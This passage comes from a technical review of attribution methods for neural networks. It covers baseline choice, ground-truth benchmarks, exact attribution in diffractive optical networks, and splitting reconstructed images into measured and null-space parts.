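For a linear decoder, each sensor's contribution is wᵢ(yᵢ − bᵢ), which depends on the baseline as well as the weights. With weights of (1, −1), readings of (3, 2) and a baseline of (0, 0), the contributions are 3 and −2. If the baseline is instead (2, 2), which is what the sensors would record with the same stray light and no signal, the contributions are 1 and 0. The decoder hasn't changed, but the suppressor's score is now zero because we are comparing the readings with those of an empty scene. We can calculate a baseline like this from a known forward model if we also know the stray light.

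In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) show the effect in a network trained on climate simulations. The network takes a map of one year's temperatures and estimates the global average with natural year-to-year fluctuations removed. It estimated 15.4 °C for a simulated 2022, and they explained this estimate using four baselines.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions that stood out |
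|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Most of the area between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

Integrated Gradients and an approximate Shapley method gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method here. The first row compares the Earth with one at freezing point, which is probably not the comparison a climate scientist wants. Gradient times input always implicitly uses a zero baseline. This is often a sensible choice if each input has had its mean subtracted, because zero then represents average conditions.

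A zero baseline can also be physically impossible. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which computes Shapley values for networks that solve differential equations, notes that a zero baseline in the heat equation means no heat. In a model of fluid seeping through a porous material, setting the permeability to zero blocks the flow. The paper recommends an average value in such cases. Yet the usual measure of how faithful the Shapley values are to the network barely changed between zero and average baselines in tests on two equations, so a good faithfulness score is not evidence that the baseline is right.

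*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another problem with Integrated Gradients. The straight line from the baseline to the input can pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the formula can include gradients that training has not constrained. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews one response, which is to average over many baselines drawn from real data. This reduces the dependence on any single baseline, but the resulting attribution combines comparisons with many different baselines.

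### Benchmarks based on known equations

Since the formulas answer different questions, a fair test needs a separate correct answer for each. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, calculated these answers for the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection with three variables:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X), dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y, dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z.

The system is chaotic, so small differences in the starting state can grow quickly. The researchers trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99% of the variance. They then differentiated the system's equations to find how strongly each final value depends on each starting value, which gave them the correct answer for the gradient. To get the correct answers for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, they used these derivatives in the formulas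 in place of the network's.

When compared with the reference built for their own type of formula, the seven methods tested gave the correct sign for 90–100% of the scores, and the sizes of their scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference. When compared with a reference for another type, they gave the correct sign for 65–76% of the scores, and the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Much of the apparent inaccuracy of attribution may therefore come from comparing methods with a reference built for a different type of formula.

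The figures for size exclude one version of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which did worse. LRP divides the output among the network's units, working backwards layer by layer, according to how much each unit contributed. This version counts only positive contributions, which makes it a poor fit for a system where opposing effects balance.

An earlier benchmark, by Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, found a similar gap between formulas. They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 points and with correlations between points taken from real observations. The output was a sum,

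F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈),

where each Cᵢ was a different zigzag of straight segments passing through zero. With a baseline of zero, which here means the average temperature, the true contribution of point i is simply Cᵢ(xᵢ). They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps and compared attributions with the true contributions on the other 100,000.

| Method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
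|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 |
| Gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the input | about 0 |
| Gradient times input | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion | about 0.8 |
| LRP, standard version | about 0.8 |

The version of LRP that counts only positive contributions again did worse than the standard one. In one case, it highlighted the Atlantic as pushing the output up when the Atlantic was pushing it down. The gradient's near-zero scores do not mean that the gradient was wrong, because it measures sensitivity and the researchers scored it against contributions.

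### Did the network learn the intended function?

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients must score 0.8 rather than 1 almost entirely because the network hasn't learned F exactly. In a sum like F, replacing xᵢ with zero changes the total by exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), so occlusion would be perfect if the network had learned F. Integrated Gradients would be too, apart from small numerical errors, because integrating the slope of Cᵢ from zero to xᵢ gives Cᵢ(xᵢ).

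Yet this network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output. Neighbouring points in the ocean have similar temperatures, so a network can attribute part of one point's effect to its neighbour and still predict well. The decoders y₁ − y₂ and y₁ − y₃ are an extreme case, since we can't tell them apart with any amount of data from working sensors. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that the comparison is fair only if the network is very close to F. They also kept the same method, gradient times input, but replaced the network with a linear regression that explained only 65% of the variance. The average correlation with the true contributions was then about 0.55.

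Higgs and colleagues found that accuracy can even point the wrong way. The Lorenz system circles around two lobes and sometimes crosses between them, and small differences grow fastest at the crossing. The network forecast best within the lobes, but there its attributions agreed least with the physics. Since the computed gradient of a network is exact, a wrong gradient means that the network itself has the wrong sensitivities. In the lobes this costs it little, because small errors don't grow much there. (Part of the difference may come from the way they measured agreement. At the crossing, one direction of change dominates, so a network can score well by getting that direction right.)

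In image benchmarks the requirement is often looser. Clark, Wilming and Haufe accepted any network with at least 80% accuracy and scored maps only for images it classified correctly. In their simplest task, a network could look only for the T and treat its absence as a sign of the L. A map that ignored the L would then describe that network accurately. They recognised this, and one of their measures doesn't penalise a map for leaving out part of the answer. But it still penalises a map for correctly showing that a network uses the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) raises the same concern about real photographs, where a network may identify a bird partly from its surroundings. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises several earlier benchmarks for tabular data because they define the right answer independently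 of the model.

When the intended function is known, researchers can tell whether an error comes from the network or the attribution formula by applying the formula to both the function and the network. If the results differ, the network has learned a different function. If they match each other but not the benchmark's answer, the formula measures something other than what the benchmark defines as correct. The comparison should include inputs that break the usual correlations, such as readings taken with a sensor covered, because two equally accurate networks can disagree on them. The comparison is unnecessary if the network's function can be calculated from its design, as it can for some optical classifiers.

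## What do interpretability methods recover in diffractive optical networks?

Anyone with a diffractive network's plate designs can calculate the function it computes. This gives attribution methods an exact formula to match, but it doesn't explain what each plate is for. Researchers have worked out the plates' roles in networks that sort twisted beams of light, although the explanation depends on how training started.

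### From plates to a formula

Lin, Rivenson and colleagues introduced the design in *All-Optical Machine Learning Using Diffractive Deep Neural Networks* (2018) with a classifier for handwritten digits. They trained five plates in a computer simulation, 3D-printed them, and lit them with terahertz radiation. Its wavelength, 0.75 mm in this case, is long enough for a 3D printer to make the plates. The input was a printed digit placed in the beam. Ten detector regions, one for each digit, were behind the last plate, and the region that received the most light gave the answer.

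Each point on a plate delays the light that reaches it and then acts as the source of a small new wave. These waves spread out, overlap and add up at the next plate. To write this down, we list the light field at the input as a vector a with one complex number per pixel, whose magnitude is the strength of the wave and whose angle is its phase. *High-dimensional spatial mode sorting and optical circuit design using multi-plane light conversion* (2022) gives the matrix form. Plate m multiplies the field by a diagonal matrix Pₘ that holds the delays, and each stretch of free space multiplies it by a fixed matrix H. With L plates, the field at the camera is Aa, where

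A = H P_L H … P₂ H P₁ H.

In earlier sections A described the instrument that produced the data, but here it describes the network. The camera records |(Aa)ᵣ|², the squared magnitude of the field at each point r. The squaring is the only nonlinear step, because the plates have no equivalent of a ReLU.

*Analysis of Diffractive Optical Neural Networks* (Mengu, Luo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the whole stack is linear and so reduces to one matrix, although a single plate generally can't produce the matrices that several plates can. It is less clear how much the linearity reduces accuracy. *Photonic AI* (2026) reports 91.2% on handwritten digits for a simulated three-plate system, and attributes its shortfall against electronic networks to the restricted type of function rather than to poor training. But Lin and colleagues' five plates also scored 91.75% in simulation, and Mengu and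 colleagues raised this to 97.18% by changing the training objective and the way they parametrised the phases. Adding plates does help in practice. Theorists have proved that depth gives digital networks certain advantages, but *Universal Function Approximation via Diffractive Optical Processors* (2026) describes a full optical equivalent of those proofs as an open problem.

The formula for A describes the design, and a real device can differ from that design. Lin and colleagues printed 50 digits that the simulated network had classified correctly, and the printed network classified 88% of them correctly. They suggest printing errors, misalignment and absorption as causes of the mismatch. Each plate absorbed about half the power that reached it.

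### Splitting a detected intensity between pixels

We can now calculate how much each input pixel contributes to the light in a detector region. Let Π be the matrix that keeps the field inside the region and sets it to zero elsewhere. The light detected there is

I = a†Ma, with M = A†ΠA,

where † means transposing and taking complex conjugates. If the input amplitudes are real numbers, positive or negative, this separates into one term per pixel:

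I = Σ a(x) Re[Ma](x).

The contribution of pixel x is a(x) Re[Ma](x). This is the light the pixel would deliver alone, a(x)²Mₓₓ, plus half of its interference with each of the other pixels. The full interference between pixels x and y is 2a(x) Re[Mₓᵧ] a(y), split equally between them.

Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives the same answer. On the straight path from the baseline to the input image a, the input is ta, with t running from 0 to 1. The gradient of I with respect to pixel x is 2t Re[Ma](x). Multiplying by a(x) and integrating over t gives a(x) Re[Ma](x), because the integral of 2t from 0 to 1 is 1.

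The Shapley value gives the same result. If we switch pixels on one at a time, each pixel adds its own light when it comes on. The interference between two pixels appears when the later one comes on, and each is the later one in half of all orders, so on average each receives half the interference. The two methods gave different results for kinetic energy because the formula squares the speed but not the mass. In an interference term each amplitude appears once, so both methods divide it equally.

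For example, suppose the plates bring light from two pixels to a detector in opposite phase, so the detector records an intensity of (a₁ − a₂)²/2. With amplitudes of 3 and 1, the intensity is 2. M is ½[[1, −1], [−1, 1]] and Ma is (1, −1), so the pixels' contributions are 3 and −1.

| Method | First pixel (amplitude 3) | Second pixel (amplitude 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −2 | 0 |
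| Gradient times input | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley value | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The detector records an intensity of 2. Covering the first pixel lowers the intensity to 0.5, so occlusion gives that pixel a score of 1.5. Covering the second pixel raises the intensity to 4.5, so its score is −2.5. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one pixel, but the scores add up to −1 rather than 2.

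The second pixel can have a negative contribution because it diverts light elsewhere. A second detector might record (a₁ + a₂)²/2, which is 8, with the first pixel contributing 6 and the second 2. Summed over both detectors, the pixels contribute 9 and 1, which equals the light each pixel sends out.

More than one split between the pixels can add up to the exact total. In this example, the first pixel alone would produce 4.5 units of light and the second 0.5, and interference removes 3 units. Optics doesn't determine how to divide that loss between the pixels. If we assigned it all to the second pixel, the contributions would be 4.5 and −2.5, which also add up to 2. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both divide the loss equally, which is a reasonable convention.

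### Evidence maps for photographs

In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) applied this split to an image classifier. In their main optical design, lenses and a trained filter process the picture before it enters four phase plates of 32 by 32 pixels each. The design sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including leopards, watches and ketches (a type of sailing boat). Nobody has built it, but in simulation its accuracy averaged 72.3% over three training runs, compared with 85.4% for a small electronic network.

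How the picture enters the network affects what the maps can show. A pixel with zero amplitude always contributes zero, because the formula multiplies by a(x). If brightness sets the amplitude, a black background can therefore never appear in the map. This undermines an earlier test of a closely related map in *Interpreting Optical Diffractive Neural Networks (ODNN) via Gradient-based Physical Activation Mapping (GPAM)*, a 2026 conference-style poster by Huang, Huang and colleagues. For correctly classified digits and clothes, the strongest point always fell on the object, but these pictures have dark backgrounds. Huang and colleagues recognise the problem and propose adding light to the background as a control.

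Tongloy and Jomtarak instead subtract each picture's average colour, so a dark detail becomes a large negative amplitude. They put the three averages in a separate block of the input.

They also have to normalise the scores. Only about 4% of the light reaches the camera's detector regions, so they divide by the total light detected, Z. Let P_g be the share of this light that lands in the regions for class g, and b_g the share expected from an input that carries no information, which is about 0.1 with ten classes. The contribution of pixel x is

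e_g(x) = a(x) Re[M_g a](x) / Z, with M_g = A†(Π_g − b_gΠ)A,

where Π_g selects the regions for class g and Π selects all the detector regions. The contributions add up to P_g − b_g, the amount by which the class exceeds its no-information share.

The equality with Integrated Gradients holds only if Z stays fixed at its value for the actual picture. P_g itself doesn't change when the whole picture gets brighter, so a path that brightens the picture from black can't account for its value. The maps also cover only the steps up to the camera, not the formula that turns the detected shares into final class probabilities.

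They also don't give contributions for raw pixels, because changing one raw pixel changes the picture's average colour and hence all the amplitudes. The block that holds the averages has its own contribution, which belongs to no location and doesn't appear in the displayed maps. In 26% of the test pictures, this omitted contribution was larger in magnitude than P_g − b_g, the total that the displayed map seems to explain.

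### Does deleting the highlighted pixels change the answer?

Tongloy and Jomtarak tested the maps by deleting pixels in order of their contribution to the true class. They set each deleted pixel to the picture's average colour, renormalised the input and classified the picture again. The table gives one trained network's accuracy on 300 test pictures, which was 73.0% before any pixels were deleted.

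| Order of deletion | 2% deleted | 5% deleted | 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | 36.3 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Occlusion | 36.0 | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times input | 37.0 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times input, for the final class probability | 31.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | 68.7 | 65.0 | 53.0 |
| Size of gradient, ignoring its sign | 67.3 | 62.0 | 41.7 |
| Amount of light in the pixel | 65.7 | 55.0 | 18.0 |
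| Random | 72.2 | 70.6 | 59.2 |

The top three rows nearly coincide, mostly for algebraic reasons. With Z fixed, gradient times input is twice the exact contribution, so it ranks the pixels in the same order. Occlusion deletes pixel x, which changes the intensity by minus twice the pixel's contribution, plus the light it would deliver alone. In the two-pixel example, deleting the first pixel changes the intensity by −6 + 4.5, or −1.5. When a thousand pixels interfere, a pixel's own light is usually a small part of the change, so occlusion ranks the pixels in nearly the same order as the exact contributions.

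The test also favours these methods by design, because deleting a pixel sets its amplitude to zero, which is the baseline that defines the contributions. Tongloy and Jomtarak acknowledge this. The test confirms that the maps rank pixels by their effect on this classifier's output, but it can't distinguish the exact method from the other two.

Plain gradients do badly because the output can be very sensitive to a pixel that is close to the average colour, so deleting that pixel changes little. Gradient times input does better than the exact map when it is computed for the final class probability, because that probability also depends on the competing classes, while the exact map covers only the light detected for one class.

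Tongloy and Jomtarak tried retraining the network on pictures with deleted pixels, because such pictures are unlike the original training data. But the pattern of deleted pixels revealed the class. A simple classifier given only the positions of the missing pixels identified the correct class for 90–98% of the test pictures.

They also made a form of null network by shuffling all the trained values in the plates and the filter. Positive contributions from the trained network fell on the object 1.37 times as much as its area would predict. The ratio was still 1.18 with shuffled values, and it was 1.42 for the light entering the network. A map concentrated on the object therefore mostly reflects how the picture was encoded. The signs of the contributions depend on training, since the signed maps from the trained and fully shuffled networks had a median correlation of zero.

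Networks trained from different random seeds also gave maps that agreed little pixel by pixel, although the maps' totals over quarters of the picture had a median correlation of 0.89. Each map is exact for its own network, so the disagreement comes from the networks. The fine detail of one map therefore can't be taken as a fact about leopards or watches.

### A shortcut in the leopard photographs

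The maps were more useful for finding a fault in the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, they showed evidence for "leopard" along the top edge of the pictures. The leopard photographs had a dark border, with an average brightness of 50 in the top row, compared with 88 one row lower and 150 in the top row of other classes. Tongloy and Jomtarak first saw this in a classifier that replaces the plates with a simulated quantum circuit, to which the same algebra applies.

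A two-pixel ring around the edge covers 23% of the picture, but for a typical leopard it held 89% of the net evidence. Replacing the ring with each picture's average colour reduced accuracy on leopards to 10% and overall accuracy from 62% to 47%. Retraining on trimmed pictures reduced the ring's share to 17% for the quantum circuit, and the share for the phase plates was 15%.

This is stronger evidence than the deletion test because the brightness measurements don't depend on the attribution formula. Occlusion would probably also have revealed the border, since its rankings match so closely. The researchers chose the trim based on the border they had noticed in test pictures, so they describe all their later accuracy figures on this dataset as exploratory. The training pictures have the same dark border.

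### Measuring contributions on the device

A map calculated from the design may be wrong for the manufactured device. In simulation, shifting each plate sideways by a quarter of a plate pixel, or four micrometres, reduced accuracy from 73% to 51%. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (Bösch, Gediz and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of discrepancy a model–reality gap.

Tongloy and Jomtarak's main contribution is a way around it, which is to measure the contributions with the camera. For any block of pixels S, the contribution to a detected intensity is

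½[I(whole picture) + I(S alone) − I(everything except S)].

In the two-pixel example, the three readings for the first pixel are 2, 4.5 and 0.5, which give 3 as before. The method doesn't require measuring the phase of the light. A full map of 32 by 32 pixels takes 2,049 camera frames, because the reading for the whole picture is reused for every block.

This was tested on an optical bench simulated in separate software. For three pictures, the maps added up almost exactly to the bench's own totals and had correlations of 0.90–0.94 with the maps calculated from the design. The pattern of light on the detectors matched the design much more closely, with an average overlap of 0.997 (1 is perfect). Small differences between a design and a device can therefore affect a pixel map more than the classification. The measurement also needs a steady laser. When the power varied randomly by 1% between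 frames, the maps had correlations of only 0.49–0.80 with those from a perfect bench.

The only physical measurements so far come from the quantum version, run on an IBM processor. The trained filter was first applied to 30 pictures on an ordinary computer, and each picture was then divided into four blocks. The measured contributions had a correlation of 0.88 with the exact ones.

Sending light backwards through the device can also produce the gradient. Bösch and colleagues show that this gives exact gradients in a linear system, even one that absorbs light, if the system is *reciprocal*, meaning that swapping a source and a detector leaves the transmission between them unchanged. Since the contribution to an intensity is half of the gradient times the input, such an experiment would provide the same map.

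### What happens at each plate?

The same split works at any depth in the stack. If we replace *a* with the field at that depth and *A* with the map from there to the camera, the contributions of all the points still add up to the detected light. Huang and colleagues use this to score points on the plates by comparing the field travelling forwards with one sent back from the detector.

However, such a map can't show what a plate does. A plate multiplies the field at each point by a phase factor, and the formula multiplies by that factor's complex conjugate, so the two cancel. The contributions are the same just before and just after the plate, whatever its pattern of delays, and change only as the light spreads through free space.

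Linear probes are no better in diffractive optical networks than in the linear networks discussed earlier. If little light is lost, a probe on the full complex field again does equally well at every depth.

*Physical Interpretation of Diffractive Optical Networks for High‐Dimensional Vortex Mode Sorting* (Wu, Fang et al., 2025) calculates the field at each plate and compares the plates with known optical transformations. The networks sort *vortex beams*, whose wavefronts twist like a corkscrew. In one turn around the beam's centre, the phase advances by l full cycles, where l is an integer. In the simplest task, the network sends beams with different values of l to different spots on a line.

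Physicists have had a two-plate solution since 2010, called the *log-polar transformation*. The first plate sends light from distance r and angle θ in the beam to a point with coordinates

u = −c ln(r/b) and v = cθ,

where b and c set the position and scale. This unwraps a ring into a straight strip. The twisted phase lθ becomes (l/c)v, which rises steadily along the strip, so the beam has become an ordinary tilted wave. The second plate corrects distortions from the unwrapping and acts as a lens. A lens focuses a tilted wave to a spot whose distance from the centre is proportional to the tilt, and therefore to l.

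Wu and colleagues trained two plates on eight of the eleven values of l from −5 to 5. They did not give the training program this solution, but the trained plates closely resembled it wherever light fell. On average, 77% of the light reached the correct spot in simulation and 72% in an experiment with a programmable phase screen. (These figures measure how much light goes to the right place, so they aren't comparable with classification accuracy.)

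The resemblance is good evidence for the form of the solution, but Wu and colleagues did not predict its scale or position in advance, because they took the parameters for the theoretical plates from the trained ones.

Their extrapolation test is more demanding. The trained plates work well only near a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres and a spacing of 20 mm. If the plates perform an angle-preserving coordinate transformation, such as the log-polar one, we can calculate how they should change for a different wavelength or spacing. Wu and colleagues calculated new plates this way, without retraining, and in simulation these worked as well as the originals over a broad range. A mistaken account of the plates would probably have failed this test.

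### When the number of plates changes

Vortex beams can also differ in their number of rings, described by a second index p. Wu and colleagues trained three plates to sort 33 beams by both indices, with l setting the horizontal position of the spot and p the vertical one. They identified two steps in the sorting. The first bends the circular beam into a sector (a slice of a disc). The second reshapes the sector into a disc and tilts the wave by an amount that depends on p. The last plate then focuses the wave. Sorting in the opposite order is possible in theory, but training never produced it.

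There is no exact formula for the second step, so Wu and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to estimate the plates for comparison. This makes the match less independent than in the two-plate case. The second step also doesn't preserve angles, so extrapolation should be less accurate, and it was. The recalculated plates still did much better than the originals at new wavelengths and spacings.

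The researchers then varied the number of plates from two to seven in simulation. They measured the correlation between the output field and its target, a strict test because the phase has to match as well as the brightness. With two plates, the correlation was only 28% and there was no recognisable solution for both indices. The correlation rose as plates were added, then levelled off at about 83% from six plates onwards.

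As Wu and colleagues added plates, single steps split into several. The four-plate network has a log-polar step, which the five-plate network performs in two stages, from circle to sector and then from sector to rectangle. With six plates, the circle-to-sector step takes three plates instead of two, and the output hardly improves. Wu and colleagues compare this to overfitting, though the extra plates seem redundant rather than harmful.

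The second plate can thus complete the sector in one network but not in another trained for the same task. A circuit-finding method that places this step on different plates in the two networks could therefore be right about both.

The choice of task probably helped these steps to appear. *High-dimensional spatial mode sorting and optical circuit design using multi-plane light conversion* suggests that an arbitrary transformation of N beams would need about 2N to 3N plates to be efficient. For 33 beams that is 66 to 99 plates, far more than Wu and colleagues used, so their networks needed a special solution. Wu and colleagues also arranged the target spots in order of l and p. This suits the log-polar transformation, which puts neighbouring values of l in neighbouring spots and could not have produced a shuffled arrangement.

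### Different plates with similar performance

All the networks with recognisable steps began training with flat plates, and repeated runs from that start gave physically identical solutions. When Wu and colleagues started with completely random phases, each run produced different plates, but the networks performed about as well. They describe the meaning of these plates as difficult to study and apparently unnecessary to know. When the starting phases were less random, training again produced the solution found from flat plates.

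*Phase mask fabrication for multi-plane light conversion using grayscale lithography* (2025) notes that the design problem for multi-plane light converters, which are similar to diffractive optical networks, has many solutions and that designers have to search through them.

The plates' delays are less free to vary than the factors in an ordinary linear network. If two plates touched, only the sum of their delays would matter, so we could add any pattern to one and subtract it from the other. With free space between the plates, this exchange is no longer exact, but training doesn't require an exact match. Two stacks can sort the chosen beams equally well and still treat other light differently, so similar performance doesn't imply that they have the same A. We can check whether they do by multiplying out the matrices for each stack.

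Evidence that a network uses the log-polar transformation must therefore come from the plates themselves, not from good sorting performance. The claim applies to networks whose training started from flat or nearly flat plates. Wu and colleagues also filtered the phases during training to keep them smooth, which may have made the steps easier to recognise.

The randomly started networks may have no short description in terms of known transformations. They could be useful for testing interpretability methods, because if a method reports a log-polar step in both kinds of network, the evidence doesn't support that result for the randomly started ones. Researchers could check whether the step is there by calculating the field at every depth.

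### Diffractive networks that form images

Some diffractive networks solve inverse problems of the kind described earlier, unlike those that classify photographs or sort beams. *Computer-free, all-optical reconstruction of holograms using diffractive networks* (2021) trained five plates to turn a hologram into an image, and *Analysis of Diffractive Neural Networks for Seeing Through Random Diffusers* (2022) studied stacks that recover an image after a random diffuser has scrambled it. *Interleaved diffractive networks for information transfer through random diffusers* (2026) presented an imager that works despite scattering throughout a volume. *Super-resolution image projection over an extended depth of field* (2025) used plates as an optical decoder for projected images.

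The exact split also applies to image formation when a steady laser lights the stack. Each output pixel has its own matrix M, so we could calculate which parts of a hologram brightened or darkened that pixel. We could also compare A with the known physics of the hologram to see how far the plates undo it. The plates stay the same for every input, so anything training has encoded in them about likely objects must be in A.

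Spatially incoherent light, such as light from an ordinary lamp, simplifies the problem. Waves from different input points don't interfere on average, so the detected brightness is a linear function of the input brightness. As a result, all the formulas except the plain gradient agree for a zero baseline. *Compressive single-pixel imaging via a wavelength-multiplexed spatially incoherent diffractive optical processor* (2026) uses such light.

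Published interpretations of diffractive networks have concentrated on classification and beam sorting. When Tongloy and Jomtarak reviewed earlier explanations in November 2026, they cited Huang and colleagues' maps for classifiers and Wu and colleagues' beam sorter. Wu and colleagues doubt that their approach would transfer directly to many imaging tasks, because ordinary pictures overlap a great deal. Their beams are *orthogonal*, meaning they have zero overlap and an ideal device can separate them perfectly. However, they mention an image-denoising network whose middle plate appears to act as a frequency filter, and suggest that such networks might be at least partly explainable.

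Many optical systems also pass the camera's output to an electronic network. Mengu and colleagues trained five plates together with one electronic layer and raised accuracy on digits to 98.71%. In such a hybrid, the quadratic formula still gives the light at each detector exactly, but it doesn't describe how the electronic layer turns that light into an answer. A deeper electronic network would bring back all the usual difficulties of attribution.

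## Can attribution separate measured data from learned expectation in image reconstruction?

Input attribution alone can't separate measured data from learned expectation. It divides a network's output among the measurements, but the learned expectations are in the network's weights. If we also know the forward model A, we can work out which image features the measurements could have determined.

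### The measured part and the null-space part

The calculation uses the *pseudoinverse* of A, written A†. Many objects may fit a noiseless measurement y, and A†y is the one whose squared pixel values have the smallest sum. *NullFlow* (2026), which presents a reconstruction method, splits any image x into two terms:

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x.

The first term is the measured part. It depends on x only through the measurement Ax, so all objects with the same measurement share it. The second term lies in the null space of A, because AA†A = A and so A(I − A†A) = 0. A reconstruction method has to get this part from its prior.

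Suppose an instrument records only the total brightness of two pixels, y = x₁ + x₂. Then A = [1, 1], and A†A replaces each pixel with the average of the two. If the true object is (1, 2), the reading is 3, the measured part is (1.5, 1.5) and the null-space part is (−0.5, 0.5).

Suppose a network was trained only on objects whose first pixel is twice as bright as the second. Given a reading of 3, it returns (2, 1). This fits the reading, so its measured part is correct, but its null-space part, (0.5, −0.5), is the negative of the true one.

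The reading y is the network's only input, so attribution from a zero baseline assigns the entire output to it. This accurately describes the network's function, (2y/3, y/3). But the reading contains no information about how to divide the brightness between the pixels, so the two-to-one ratio came from training.

Networks with other priors would treat the same reading differently:

| Prior | Output for y = 3 | Change in output per unit of y | Contribution of y from a zero baseline |
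|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel twice as bright | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (2, 1) |
| Pixels equally bright | (1.5, 1.5) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Second pixel twice as bright | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 2) |
| First pixel brighter by 1 | (2, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The networks in the first and last rows return the same image, but their attributions differ. Both add a difference between the pixels that the instrument didn't measure. The first network scales this difference with the reading, so attribution assigns it to the reading. The last network adds the same difference whatever the reading is, so it would return (0.5, −0.5) even for a reading of zero, and attribution leaves that amount unassigned.

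*Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) describes how, in general, a measurement gives no direct signal about the null-space part, but a learned prior can predict that part from the measured one. Attribution correctly shows that the output depends on the measurement, but not whether the dependence is physical or a learned association.

We can distinguish them by applying the split to the gradient. For the first network, (2/3, 1/3) = (1/2, 1/2) + (1/6, −1/6). The first term is A†, and the second is how fast the prior's contribution grows with the reading.

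### Hallucinations and noise

*Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination in a reconstruction. Some invented features contradict the measurement, while others fit it but go beyond what it justifies. For example, if the measurement is the sum of two pixels and the reading is 3, an output of (2, 2) contradicts it. An output of (2, 1) fits, but the reading doesn't justify the difference between the pixels. Simulating the measurement from the output can reveal only the first kind.

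*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) finds errors of the second kind in CT-like imaging by comparing the null-space part of a reconstruction with that of the true object. This requires knowing the true object, which is possible in simulation but not for a real patient.

Noise makes the boundary between measured data and learned expectation less clear. The blurred two-pixel camera discussed earlier has no null space, but a good estimate still relied on the prior because the camera recorded the difference between the pixels weakly. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* therefore uses a truncated pseudoinverse, which leaves out anything the instrument records too weakly to recover stably, so what counts as measured depends on the cut-off.

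Some designers build networks that separate measured data from learned expectation. *NPN* (2025) describes *null-space networks*, which use A to confine what the trained part adds to the null space of A. With exact projections and no noise, we can identify the prior's contribution without an attribution method.

### How much of a CT image comes from the prior?

For ordinary networks, we have to calculate the split after reconstruction. In *DM4CT*, Shi, Pelt and Batenburg (2026) did this for CT reconstructions made with *diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A CT scanner's matrix is too large to calculate A† directly, so they simulate a scan of the reconstruction, convert the scan back into an image with Aᵀ, subtract a multiple of that image from the reconstruction, and repeat until the simulated scan is nearly blank. The remaining image is the null-space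 part. In the two-pixel example, one step is enough, because half of Aᵀ × 3 is (1.5, 1.5), and subtracting this from (2, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5).

They compared three ways of making a diffusion model respect a noiseless scan from 40 angles. DPS, which nudges the image towards the data at each step, left the most in the null space. ReSample, which also solves for an image that fits the data, left less, and PGDM, which uses an approximate pseudoinverse, was in between. A smaller null-space part isn't necessarily a more accurate one. On medical scans with the same settings, ReSample scored 32.0 decibels, DPS 30.8 and PGDM 30.3. (These are peak signal-to-noise ratios, or PSNR. A gain of three decibels means about half the squared error.)

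The size of the null-space part can also be a misleading guide to its importance. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (2026) used an approximate version of the split, which assigned 99.63% of the sum of a reconstruction's squared pixel values to the measured part without noise and 99.73% with noise. The remainder was mostly edges and fine detail, which may be what a radiologist is looking for. In the two-pixel example, the null-space part accounts for 10% of the sum of the squared values of (2, 1), but it determines which pixel is brighter.

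Another approach is to draw many reconstructions from the same measurement and see where they differ. Shi and colleagues did this with ten reconstructions and found the most variation near edges. However, reconstructions can agree on a feature that the scanner didn't measure. For example, if a model has learned that the first pixel is always twice as bright as the second, it will return (2, 1) every time.

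### Jacobians as local filters

The *Jacobian* J of a reconstruction network is the matrix of its gradients. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output pixel i changes with reading j. Row i is therefore a local filter, made up of the weights the network uses to combine small changes in the readings into a change in pixel i.

In a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, each input determines which ReLUs are on. While that pattern stays the same, the network computes f(y) = Jy + b. The vector b comes from biases, which are constants added inside the network. Gradient times input leaves b unassigned, just as it did with the constant difference in the table above.

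Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed all these constants from four network designs that clean noisy photographs. For such a network,

f(y) = Jy

exactly, so each output pixel is a weighted sum of the noisy pixels with nothing left over. Scaling the input also scales the output by the same factor, and leaves J unchanged. J is therefore constant along the straight path from a black image to y, which means that Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as gradient times input. The two methods can't disagree here about how to divide the output.

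The change also made the networks more robust. A bias-free network trained on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, still worked well at 90, but the ordinary version did not.
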